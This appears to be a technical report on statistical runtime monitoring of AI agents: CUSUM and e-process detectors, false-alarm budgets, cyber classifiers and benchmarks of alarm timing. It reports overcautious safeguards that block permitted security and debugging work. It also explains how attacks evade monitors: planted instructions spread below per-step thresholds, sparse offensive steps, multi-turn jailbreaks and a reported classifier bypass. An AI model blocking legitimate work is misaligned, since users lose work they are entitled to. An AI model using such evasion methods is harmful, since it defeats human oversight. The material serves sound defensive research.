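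The player's fortune in such a game is an *e-process*, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop, provided the harmless explanation is true. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) builds one in the same way, by multiplying together one factor per observation. *Ville's inequality* then bounds the chance of a false alarm:

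P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An e-process bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks the result. An ordinary significance test assumes a fixed amount of data, so repeating it after every step will eventually produce a false positive. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) relies on this bound to decide when a model can stop reasoning. Its null hypothesis restricts only average values given the past, not the whole distribution.

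An e-process that started at step 1 would still lose nearly all its money by step 500, for the same reason that the plain sum falls to −76. An *e-detector* avoids this by starting a new game with a new dollar at every step. If M is the total money across all the games, each step replaces M with (M + 1) multiplied by 10 or by 0.816. In harmless work, the expected total grows by at most the dollar added each step. A monitor that raises an alarm when M reaches 10,000 will therefore run for at least 10,000 harmless steps on average before a false alarm. CUSUM has the same guarantee, but the e-detector's does not assume independence.

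The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the test detects an attack, which depends on how well the bets match the attack. The guarantee also holds only if the 2% limit is true for every kind of harmless step. A 5% limit would be easier to defend, but it would make each flag weaker evidence of an attack.

### Trials against attacks

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) applies CUSUM to jailbreaks in which a user leads a chatbot towards harmful content over several innocent-looking messages. Before each reply, a small network computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the internal activations of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B. *SafeDream* converts this score to log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations (κ), and adds the result to a running sum, which it resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative.

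If the sum enters a grey zone below the threshold, a second network simulates what might follow. It draws eight continuations from past attacks and eight from harmless conversations, each three messages long. If the two sets lead to very different levels of risk, the monitor raises the alarm early.

The main test set has about 30,000 attacks, each paired with a harmless conversation on the same topic. The attacks average around five messages. The last column below shows the number of messages from the alarm to the model's first compliance.

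| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 messages |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 messages |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 messages |

CUSUM removed over 40% of the false alarms, but it also delayed detection and missed more attacks. A higher threshold on the version without CUSUM might have had a similar effect, but Yan and colleagues do not compare the two versions at equal false alarm rates. The evidence that the order of events matters is better. The system ranked the attack above the harmless conversation in 91% of pairs, but in only 63% when the messages were shuffled.

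Because κ equals the harmless average, the sum has no tendency to fall during harmless work, and chance alone will eventually carry it over any threshold. This hardly matters over five messages, but over 500 steps the monitor would need a larger κ, such as the midpoint between the harmless and hostile averages.

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, comes closer to the payment case by testing prompt injection against agents that use tools. The attacks spread their planted instructions over a session so that each one scores below a per-step detector's threshold. On tasks that involved copying code repositories, a CUSUM over those scores ranked attacks above harmless insertions 71% of the time. On a broader set of actions, the figure was 17%, worse than guessing, because the detector gave hostile and harmless steps nearly the same score.

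The first result is based on four attacks and six harmless sessions, so it shows little about the size of the benefit. The explanation for the failure is more convincing. If a monitor flags steps equally often before and after the turn, every log-likelihood ratio is zero, K is zero, and no threshold helps. Corll tried the full range of CUSUM settings, and none worked.

### Trials on agents' errors

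The larger studies concern unintentional failures. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitored 2,823 agent sessions for failures such as looping, repeated tool errors and drifting from the goal. A small network trained on healthy sessions predicted the next step's measurements, including the content of the output and details of the action. A CUSUM then added up how far each step departed from the prediction. The whole process took under a millisecond per step.

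The CUSUM monitor's advantage over a measure without memory grew with the number of steps remaining after the failure began. It detected 9 percentage points more failures when at most three steps remained, 14 points more with four to eight, and 40 points more with nine or more, as expected from the delay formula. This suggests that accumulating evidence across steps would help in the payment session, where the attack runs for 100 steps, but would help little with an agent that deletes a database in one step.

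Moving the monitor to a different agent was much harder. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and deployed it on another with the same tasks and tools, the monitor did no better than chance and raised an alarm in 75% of healthy sessions. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked failing sessions above healthy ones 88.5% of the time. No monitor of this type detected slow drift away from the goal, since each step looked much like the one before.

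The monitor caught 31% of unsafe sessions in ATBench, one of Dubey's outside test sets. ATBench has no labels for when the unsafe behaviour began, so it can't be used to measure how early the alarms came. On another set of sessions, simple checks that recalculated an agent's totals and confirmed its required calls caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy sessions. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Where a definite rule exists, such as a list of authorised systems, a monitor should check it directly before looking for statistical signs of a violation.

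*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) uses e-processes to predict whether an agent will give a wrong answer. After each step, a separate model scores the work so far. A classifier trained on earlier sessions then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that sequence of scores is in unsuccessful sessions than in successful ones. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold that limits the chance of ever flagging a successful session. Because the ratio is estimated, its expected value in successful sessions may exceed 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

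Their remedy is to record the highest value that the ratio reaches in each of a set of successful sessions and choose a threshold that few of those maxima exceed. The method then holds false alarms to the chosen rate with high probability, whatever the errors in the ratio. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful sessions:

| Method | Wrong answers caught | Successful sessions stopped |
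|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores with a fixed threshold | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught the most failing sessions of the methods that stayed clearly below the false-alarm limit. With the limit at 30%, it stopped failing sessions on a set of mathematics problems after 5.5 steps on average, while its competitors took at least 6.8. But a false-alarm limit of 30 or 40% would be intolerable in a security monitor, and the method treats each session as wholly good or bad, so it doesn't model a change partway through. Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting unsafe sessions only as a possible future use.

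A third study of errors, Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), measures how much accumulation contributes. The task is to detect when a model's text starts to depart from its sources. All the detectors had a mean time to false alarm of 100 tokens. A simple linear score took 31 tokens to raise the alarm, counting only the cases it caught. A better score without memory took 18, and adding CUSUM reduced this to 13, so most of the improvement came from the better score. The best detector took 11.5 tokens, still about nine times slower than the theoretical minimum, and caught only 24% of cases.

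### Where the assumptions fail

Like the hidden Markov model, CUSUM gives too much weight to several steps that look suspicious for the same reason. Suppose the monitor still flags 2% of harmless steps, but half of all flags are immediately followed by another. Runs of flags then begin about every 100 steps, and one run in eight contains at least four flags. Those runs alone would cause a false alarm about every 800 steps, far short of the guaranteed 10,000.

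*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that the relevant change is in the distribution of each score given everything before it. In practice, a repeated flag should count only for the evidence it adds to the first. It should add nothing if it is equally likely to follow the first flag in harmless and hostile work. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Shiryaev's rule can stay close to optimal for dependent observations if those conditional distributions are known and evidence accumulates at a rate that settles to a steady average. But learning the distributions takes far more data than estimating two flag rates, and discounting repeated flags slows detection of an attack that keeps triggering the same warning.

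Corrections based on theory can also be badly wrong. Itkin's scores were strongly correlated from one token to the next. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, but the formula that ignores correlation predicted 6 and the one that corrects for it predicted 126.

A simpler remedy is to treat the session as the unit, as Dubey and Sadhuka and colleagues do, and set the threshold from the highest sum reached in each harmless session. Steps within a session can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the sessions are independent and resemble future ones. This method needs a lot of data. With E-valuator's usual settings, limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless sessions requires at least 765 such sessions just to set the threshold, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 10,000. The sessions used to set the threshold must also be as long as the ones it will monitor.

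Ordinary work also changes phase. An engineer's agent may finish reading logs and start editing files and restarting services, steps that a monitor flags more often. If the flag rate for harmless steps rises above about 8%, the example's CUSUM climbs during legitimate work. At 10%, it would raise an alarm after about 120 steps, having detected a real change that the engineer wanted.

To account for legitimate phase changes, the monitor can use a separate baseline for each phase or a hidden Markov model that includes permitted phases among its states. Each baseline needs its own harmless examples, and the monitor must recognise the phase without relying on the agent's own account. A baseline that updates during the session needs less preparation, but a slow attack can shift it until the attack looks normal. Freezing the baseline when the cumulative sum begins to rise reduces that risk but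 makes false alarms more likely after a legitimate change.

The 20% flag rate after the turn is the least certain number in the example, because few organisations have enough recorded attacks to estimate it. Guessing too low adds little delay. If the monitor flags 40% of attack steps, a CUSUM designed for 20% takes about 12 steps to detect the attack, compared with 10 for one designed for 40%. Guessing too high is worse, because if the true rate is 10%, the delay is about 120 steps and the attack in the example ends before then. At that rate, the sum would behave exactly as it does in the harmless repair phase, so no threshold could separate the two cases.

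Running several CUSUMs, each designed for a different rate, protects against guessing the rate wrong. Four of them can together keep a false-alarm guarantee of 10,000 steps if each uses the threshold for 40,000, which is 10.6 instead of 9.21. The CUSUM designed for a 20% rate would then take about 36 steps instead of 31. Running several still doesn't help if the monitor barely reacts to the attack.

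Finally, offensive steps may be sparse. If only one step in five after the turn is openly part of the attack and the rest look like ordinary work, the overall flag rate falls to 5.6%, and the sum designed for 20% declines even during the attack. A CUSUM redesigned for 5.6% would have a K of 0.022 and would need about 410 steps, roughly thirteen times as many as when every step is openly part of the attack. In a similar case plotted by Veeravalli and Banerjee, Shiryaev's rule takes about 500 observations to detect a shift too small to see in the raw data.

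A monitor could recover the lost speed by leaving uninformative steps out of the sum. If it counted only logins, changes to files and connections to new systems, long stretches of reading would no longer dilute the evidence, but it would miss an attack that consists mostly of reading confidential files. It could instead take scope and the source of credentials into account when scoring each step, which raises K directly. That requires the structured record of a session-level monitor, and someone has to state the scope.

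## False alarms over thousands of steps

A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand raises a false alarm in nearly every session of a few thousand steps, though its errors are hardly noticeable in sessions of a few dozen.

### From steps to sessions

Suppose a monitor flags a harmless step with probability a, and its errors on different steps are independent. It passes one step with probability 1 − a and all n steps of a harmless session with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

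1 − (1 − a)^n.

If a is 0.1%, a harmless session of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. In the running example, the simple monitor flags 2% of harmless steps, so the chance of at least one false flag in the 500 steps before the turn is over 99.99%. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode, the chance would be 33% over 100 reviewed actions and 98% over 1,000.

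By the same formula, keeping false flags to a share B of sessions requires a to be at most 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n), which is close to B/n when B is small. For a limit of 1% of sessions at 1,000 steps each, the highest allowed rate is about 0.001%, or one harmless step in 100,000. Auto mode's measured rate is 400 times higher. To be 95% confident that a rate is that low, a tester would need about 300,000 independent harmless steps without a single flag.

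### Errors that come in clusters

Real errors are rarely independent, because a monitor usually errs for a reason that persists, such as an unfamiliar tool or a task that mentions attacks. Suppose 2% of sessions involve security work, and a monitor falsely flags 5% of the steps in those sessions and none elsewhere. The average rate is 0.1% per step, so the formula predicts false flags in 63% of 1,000-step sessions. But only the 2% that involve security work would have any, with about 50 each. The formula greatly overestimates the chance of a false flag for ordinary users and underestimates it for security workers, who are almost certain to get one.

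The budget of 0.001% per step is still safe on average, because the share of sessions with a false flag can't exceed n × a, which is 1% here, no matter how the errors depend on each other. But those false flags could all fall on one user in a hundred, who gets an alarm in every session. The per-step rate also has to be measured on sessions as long as the ones being monitored, because Yang and colleagues found that some language-model judges rate harmless sessions as more suspicious as the record gets longer.

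Claude users ran into clustered errors in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once Anthropic's safeguards had treated something in a conversation as a violation, they could reject even a simple follow-up message, and researchers had to start a new session. A mistaken judgement near the start can therefore cause errors at every later step.

False alarms can also affect a user's later sessions. Vaughan (2026) reports in a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, that repeated flags in OpenAI's Codex could lead the company to send all of an account's requests to a less capable model until the user went through a verification programme or the restriction ended.

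### Four ways to state an error budget

An operator can limit false alarms per step, per session or per 1,000 agent-hours, or set a minimum mean time to false alarm. The budgets in the table are invented and allow about the same risk of a false alarm in a 1,000-step session. They assume that the agent takes 500 steps an hour and that false alarms occur at a steady rate.

| Budget | Chance of a false alarm in 50 steps | Chance in 5,000 steps | What else affects it |
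|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% of steps | 0.05% | 4.9% | What counts as a step |
| 1% of sessions | 1% | 1% | Where one session ends and the next begins |
| 5 alarms per 1,000 agent-hours | 0.05% | 4.9% | How fast the agent works |
| Mean of 100,000 steps to a false alarm | 0.05% | 4.9% | Whether alarms bunch together |

Only the per-session budget protects a user with a long task. It allows the monitor one-hundredth as many false alarms per step in the 5,000-step session as in the 50-step one, which slows detection. The added delay is modest for the running example's CUSUM if the assumptions behind its false-alarm guarantee hold. Because that guarantee grows exponentially with the threshold, the delay would rise from about 29 steps to 44.

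A per-session budget also depends on where one session ends and the next begins, which is arbitrary. An engineer who splits the 5,000-step task into 100 sessions of 50 steps raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 1% to 63%, though the agent does the same work. Session length is also unknown in advance. A designer could spread the 1% over an unlimited number of steps by allowing a false-alarm chance of 1%/(t(t + 1)) at step t, since these allowances add up to 1%. But at step 501 the allowance would be about four in a hundred million, so strict that the monitor would miss most attacks. Setting a budget for each block of 1,000 steps is more practical, though very long sessions then have a higher chance of a false alarm.

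Agent-hours are the most useful unit for planning reviewers' work. At five false alarms per 1,000 agent-hours, a company whose agents work 10,000 hours a day can expect 50 false alarms a day, however the work is divided. If a new model takes twice as many steps an hour, the permitted false-alarm rate per step halves.

A mean time to false alarm can hide large differences between sessions. A monitor with a mean of 100,000 steps could raise a false alarm almost immediately in half of all sessions and after 200,000 steps in the rest. An operator therefore needs at least two limits on false alarms, one per session for the people whose work the monitor interrupts and one per agent-hour for the people who review the alarms.

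### Why most alarms are false

Because attacks are rare, almost all of a monitor's alarms can be false even when it meets its budget. Axelsson (1999) applied this point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and argued, against the usual view at the time, that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warned that a useful precision (the share of alarms that are real) may require a false alarm rate too low for some detectors to reach.

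For a base rate b, recall r and a false positive rate f, all counted per session, Bayes' rule gives

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose that one session in 100,000 turns into an attack, and that the monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions. Ten million sessions then contain 100 attacks. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

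Better recall would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 attacks, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that to one in 112. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless session in 111,000.

Reviewing so many alarms is expensive, even if software does a second-stage review. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI staff who respond to high-priority alerts about its internal agents must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At half an hour each, the false alarms in the example would take 50,000 hours to review, or more than 550 hours for every attack found. Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to disable a detector or ignore it, according to lecture notes from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*.

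A monitor can improve precision by checking only the kinds of sessions where attacks are more common. If it checked only sessions in which the agent used a password it had found, and one in 1,000 of those were attacks, about one alarm in 12 would be real at the same error rates. But the monitor would miss every attack that didn't involve a found password. Its false positive rate would probably also rise, because harmless sessions in this group look more like attacks than other harmless sessions do.

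An operator can also wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem, that acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, but ignoring all signals makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that include a waiting time before the response. How long an operator can safely wait depends on the damage an attacker could do in the meantime.

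### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the session is under attack. Acting on a harmless session costs c_false, and failing to act on a real attack costs c_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_false, and the expected cost of not acting is p × c_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

Suppose the agent in the payment example is about to delete a production database that has no backup. Suppose also that pausing by mistake costs $50 of an engineer's time and allowing a hostile deletion costs $1 million (both figures are invented). The threshold is 50/1,000,050, so the monitor should pause the session if the probability of an attack is higher than about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

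If one alarm in 1,100 is real, that probability of about 0.09% is well above this threshold. Pausing the deletion is therefore worthwhile, even though almost every pause will be a mistake. For each $1 million loss prevented, pausing at every alarm interrupts about 1,100 harmless sessions, which costs roughly $55,000.

If the next action would instead copy log files, and a hostile copy would cost $5,000, the threshold rises to about 1%, so the same alarm would not justify a pause. In the earlier hidden Markov example, the probability of an attack was 0.5% after the login at step 501 and 19% a step later. With those probabilities, the monitor would stop a deletion right after the login but let one copying step go ahead before pausing.

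The weight given to a miss should include only the harm that acting now would prevent. When the next action is reversible, the monitor can usually wait for another step of evidence with little added risk. An irreversible action can only be stopped beforehand, which justifies a much lower alarm threshold. The disruption from a false alarm also varies. Pausing an agent may delay the work by a minute if its user is at the keyboard, but by eight hours if it is running a migration overnight.

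The rule also needs p to be a real probability, which many judges' suspicion scores are not. The harm is easier to estimate for a deleted database than for stolen data. The result depends on whose losses count, because the company that sets the threshold doesn't bear all the harm from a missed attack or all the trouble from a false alarm.

### Who gets flagged

A large share of the false alarms affect security researchers and penetration testers, because their permitted work looks most like an attack. The best published evidence comes from the cyber classifiers that AI companies run on their most capable models. These classifiers mostly look for misuse by the user rather than an agent's turn to offensive action during a session, but they have the same difficulty determining whether work is authorised.

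In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead. This figure counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, not only cybersecurity.

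The average also obscures differences in session length and type of work. cozypet's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that an agent's session may include hundreds of tool calls, each of which could trigger a classifier. If a 5% rate applied to 40-action sessions, for example, and errors were independent, 72% of 1,000-action sessions would trigger the safeguards. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary work, because the flags cluster on certain subjects. *Claude Fable 5*, by the penetration-testing firm CovertSwarm, objects to this clustering because, for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job".

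Anthropic also intends many of the blocks that a professional would call mistakes. It divides cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses. Penetration testing, red teaming (simulating an attacker to test defences) and bug bounties are high-risk uses, which Fable 5 blocks by default. Anthropic accepts that these are part of security professionals' daily work, and that only the person's identity and authorisation distinguish them from an attack. Blocking a tester who is working under contract is therefore consistent with the policy. Debugging, log analysis and incident response are benign uses, so blocks on them count as false positives. Most of the first 500 steps of the payment investigation are benign uses.

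Later versions triggered less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. In November, Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60% in early testing, though the classifiers still block penetration testing (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting...*). The new safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, in Anthropic's view. But these figures are relative changes in all blocks, so they don't measure the share of harmless sessions that the classifiers still interrupt.

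Anthropic's test on defensive work comes closer to measuring false positives. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable and has a smaller safety margin. If the language model and the classifier both misclassify the same defensive work as an attack, this method will miss the error.

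OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives no false-alarm rate, but it predicted that the safeguards on the Astra model would at first cause more friction than OpenAI ultimately wants. They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API, where many unattended agents run, the task stops. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This makes sense if the risk assessment is sound, but an account that looks risky because of earlier false alarms will receive more of them.

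In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude found one problem, which had a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weights model. The post is one person's account and doesn't identify the Claude model. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on one's own systems, and that a block does not in itself mean the user broke the rules.

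Professionals have similar complaints. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group says a researcher can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A monitor that lets defenders search for flaws but not reproduce them leaves them with a list of unconfirmed flaws. The report also describes the same request getting a full answer one day and a refusal on another.

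### Verified access

AI companies have responded with programmes that relax the safeguards for people they have checked. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these programmes to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Attackers should be rarer among verified users, and this lower base rate makes the same suspicious request less likely to be part of an attack.

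Anthropic's programme has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access covers testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days. It verifies the applicant's identity and normally requires permission to retain data so that it can look for misuse. techtipsy objected to the wait, the identity check and the data retention.

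Individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can get only Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get the level designed for penetration testing. Security firms can, but their access covers their own code and infrastructure, and they need separate approval for each service that uses the model on customers' systems.

Anthropic (2026) told an applicant in a letter that even approved organisations may get false positives on permitted work, and that they can report them through a form. These reports help improve the classifier but are unlikely to save a session already under way.

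OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. The program's conditions limit the work to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Vaughan (2026) collected user reports of weeks-long waits, and one report that false positives had blocked the verification process itself.

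These programmes establish who the user is, but not whether a session stays within scope. A planted instruction can hijack a verified tester's agent, and the agent can also stray onto a neighbouring company's servers while trying to be thorough. Relaxing the monitor for a verified user's whole session may make these turns harder to catch. The monitor would do better to use verification as evidence about the user's purpose and still check each action against the systems the contract covers.

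### Strict and lenient thresholds

Anthropic argues that classifiers should be strict because attackers can adapt. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block. If an attacker gets slightly past the threshold, the requests that get through will mostly come from this margin, and the harmful ones will remain blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. Another model usually answers the blocked request, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a refusal would be.

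A missed attack can also do serious harm to the provider. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users for more than two weeks. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

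The same episode supports the case for leniency. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so blocking Fable 5 from finding them denied attackers little. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the government's restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They were protesting the loss of whole models, not classifier errors, but a classifier that blocks defensive research causes some of the same harm.

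Under the cost rule, the threshold in a long agent session should depend on the action. Reading logs and host lists seldom does irreversible damage, so a low threshold would mainly interrupt engineers. Deleting data, sending it outside the company or using a credential on an unlisted system can justify a pause at a much lower probability of offensive action, especially if an authorised person can quickly approve the step. Handing the work to a weaker model is less attractive in a long session than in a chat, because the weaker model may be unable to finish the task.

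Strict safeguards can also reduce the number of attacks a provider sees. InternetUA reports that some security teams already run open models on their own machines after repeated refusals. Criminals can do the same. When professionals leave, the provider's false positive rate falls, but its monitors no longer cover their sessions, including any in which an agent turns from investigation to attack.

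## How early monitors find the turn

A monitor's per-session accuracy, precision and recall are the same whether it raises the alarm at step 300, 502 or 600 of the payment example, but only the alarm at step 502 could limit the damage.

*StepShield* also scores when a monitor first flags a session. It compares the step of that first flag, s_d, with the step at which the agent departs from its authorised task, s_r.

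The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected attacks that the monitor first flags at the turn or up to three steps later (s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3). An alarm before the turn does not count. The rate excludes missed attacks, so a monitor that caught only one attack in a hundred would score 100% if it flagged that attack within this window. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all attacks that the monitor catches in time.

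The *intervention gap* is the average of s_d − s_r. It resembles the detection delay of a change detector, except that early alarms count as negative. An alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to zero, which looks like perfect timing.

*Tokens saved* is the share of the agent's text from the turn onwards that the alarm prevents from taking effect. It excludes sessions in which the alarm came before the turn, so monitors that usually fire too soon score better than they should.

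The simple monitor in the payment example would do well on recall but badly on these measures. Its first flag comes at about step 50 on average, long before the turn. Its recall per session would be almost 100%, but its early intervention rate would be almost zero and its intervention gap about −450 steps.

### Pattern rules and a language-model judge

The benchmark contains 9,429 coding-agent sessions that GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote from 127 incident patterns. Some patterns come from agents the researchers had observed in production, and others from attack catalogues and reports of AI failures. Each attack session is paired with a clean session on the same task and has a label marking the step where the agent diverges. Four reviewers with security backgrounds, who also co-wrote the paper, agreed well on that step (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

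The main results use 216 held-out sessions, half of them attacks, built from incident patterns that were not used to develop the monitors. The monitors received one proposed action at a time, before it ran.

| Monitor | Attacks flagged | Clean sessions flagged | Detections within three steps of the turn | Intervention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 pattern rules | 86% | 78% | 23% | −5.0 steps |
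| 23 categories of policy constraint | 24% | 25% | 8% | −5.3 steps |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | 95% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 steps |
| Rules, with the judge for uncertain steps | 76% | 44% | 40% | −2.7 steps |

A monitor that flagged every session at a random step would score 24% for timing, so the pattern rules did no better than chance. They match code that also appears in ordinary work, and most of their alarms in attack sessions came before anything had gone wrong. The judge typically flagged the exact step where the agent diverged. Running the rules before the judge cut model calls by about three-quarters but brought back many of the rules' premature alarms.

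Such rules can also miss unsafe actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 long agent runs and found that a scan using only text patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

The judge's detections were least often timely for privilege escalation (72%) and data exfiltration (78%). The rate was 89% for covert persistence and 100% for destructive actions, supply chain attacks and the hijacking of computing resources. Each category has only about 18 attacks, so these figures could be off by as much as 19 points. Still, the two hardest categories are the ones most like the payment example, where an intruder's login and copying of data could pass for administration.

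The same judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 paired sessions. It caught 62% of attacks, flagged 36% of clean sessions, and made 59% of its detections within three steps of the turn. The paper attributes this to the clean sessions in the set being unusually hard for the judge. That could account for the false positives, but not for the fall in recall from 95% to 62%, because recall depends only on the attack sessions.

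Timing in the larger set also got worse as sessions got longer. The early intervention rate was 71% in sessions of 3 to 8 steps and 47% in sessions of 15 to 20. Part of this drop is expected, because a window of a few steps covers more of a short session. The position of the turn is more informative. The rate was 68% when the turn came in the first quarter of a session and 49% when it came in the last. A turn in the last quarter leaves few steps in which an alarm could be late, so nearly all the badly timed alarms in those sessions must have come before the turn.

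The sessions average only about 13 steps, but the payment session has 500 harmless steps before its turn, and any of them could set off a premature alarm. If the judge's 5.6% false positive rate came from independent errors on single steps, it would raise a false alarm before step 501 in about 90% of such sessions.

GPT-4.1-mini is now an old model. Two others tested on the held-out sessions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, made 97% and 93% of their detections within three steps. Counting the attacks they missed, all three models caught about 85% of attacks in time. Three security engineers who reviewed 100 attack sessions had a joint early intervention rate of 92%.

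Attacks make up 8.1% of the benchmark's main test set, and at that rate 60% of the judge's alarms would be real. If one session in 100,000 contained an attack, the same error rates would make about one alarm in 5,900 real. With o4-mini, about one in 1,000 would be real, but that estimate depends on a single false alarm in 108 clean sessions, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

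### Locating the risky step in longer sessions

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the risky steps when given the complete record. Its 596 sessions average 24 steps, and the risky ones contain no attacker. In one example, an agent rescheduling a meeting fails to check the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. Among the ways a session can turn, the risky sessions therefore most closely match overreach.

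The models had to decide whether each session was unsafe, which steps were risky, and which of twelve types of failure each risky step showed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Auditor | Safe or unsafe session | Risky step, to within three steps | Risky step and type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 91.0 | 89.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
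| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 52.3 | 33.6 |

The strict F1 scores in the last column are much lower than the scores in the first. The best in any configuration was 37.9, by Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning off. But much of the drop occurs because strict F1 also requires naming the type of failure. The middle column matters more for someone deciding which changes to undo, who mainly needs the location.

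Even a location score of 58 is less impressive than it seems, because a margin of three steps either way covers seven of the 24 steps in an average session. Two random guesses would have nearly an even chance of landing within that margin of any given risky step.

Wang and colleagues also cut the unsafe sessions just after the first risky action, to match what a live monitor would see, and mixed them with harmless prefixes. The best score for telling the two apart was 64.4, compared with 80.3 on whole sessions. Most models tended to call the prefixes safe, probably because much of the evidence of a failure comes from its consequences.

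Labels made for other purposes don't solve the problem either. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that 54% of the unsafe actions fell on steps that the reference labels marked as correct, which is possible because a step can advance the task and still be unsafe.

### Alarms that come too soon

Models that decide again at every step whether to interrupt usually make the opposite error. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two points in each of 1,139 model-written sessions. The first is the earliest observable sign of danger, such as a warning that certain files are critical. The second is the step that would make harm irreversible, such as a command to delete those files in bulk without confirmation. A monitor should interrupt between the two.

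On average, the 16 models tested interrupted too early in 46.6% of sessions and too late in 0.4%. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted within the window and correctly named the danger in 40.7% of sessions. Because it had to choose among 13 kinds of danger, this figure understates how often it interrupted within the window. The test covers kitchens and laboratories as well as computers, and newer models may do better.

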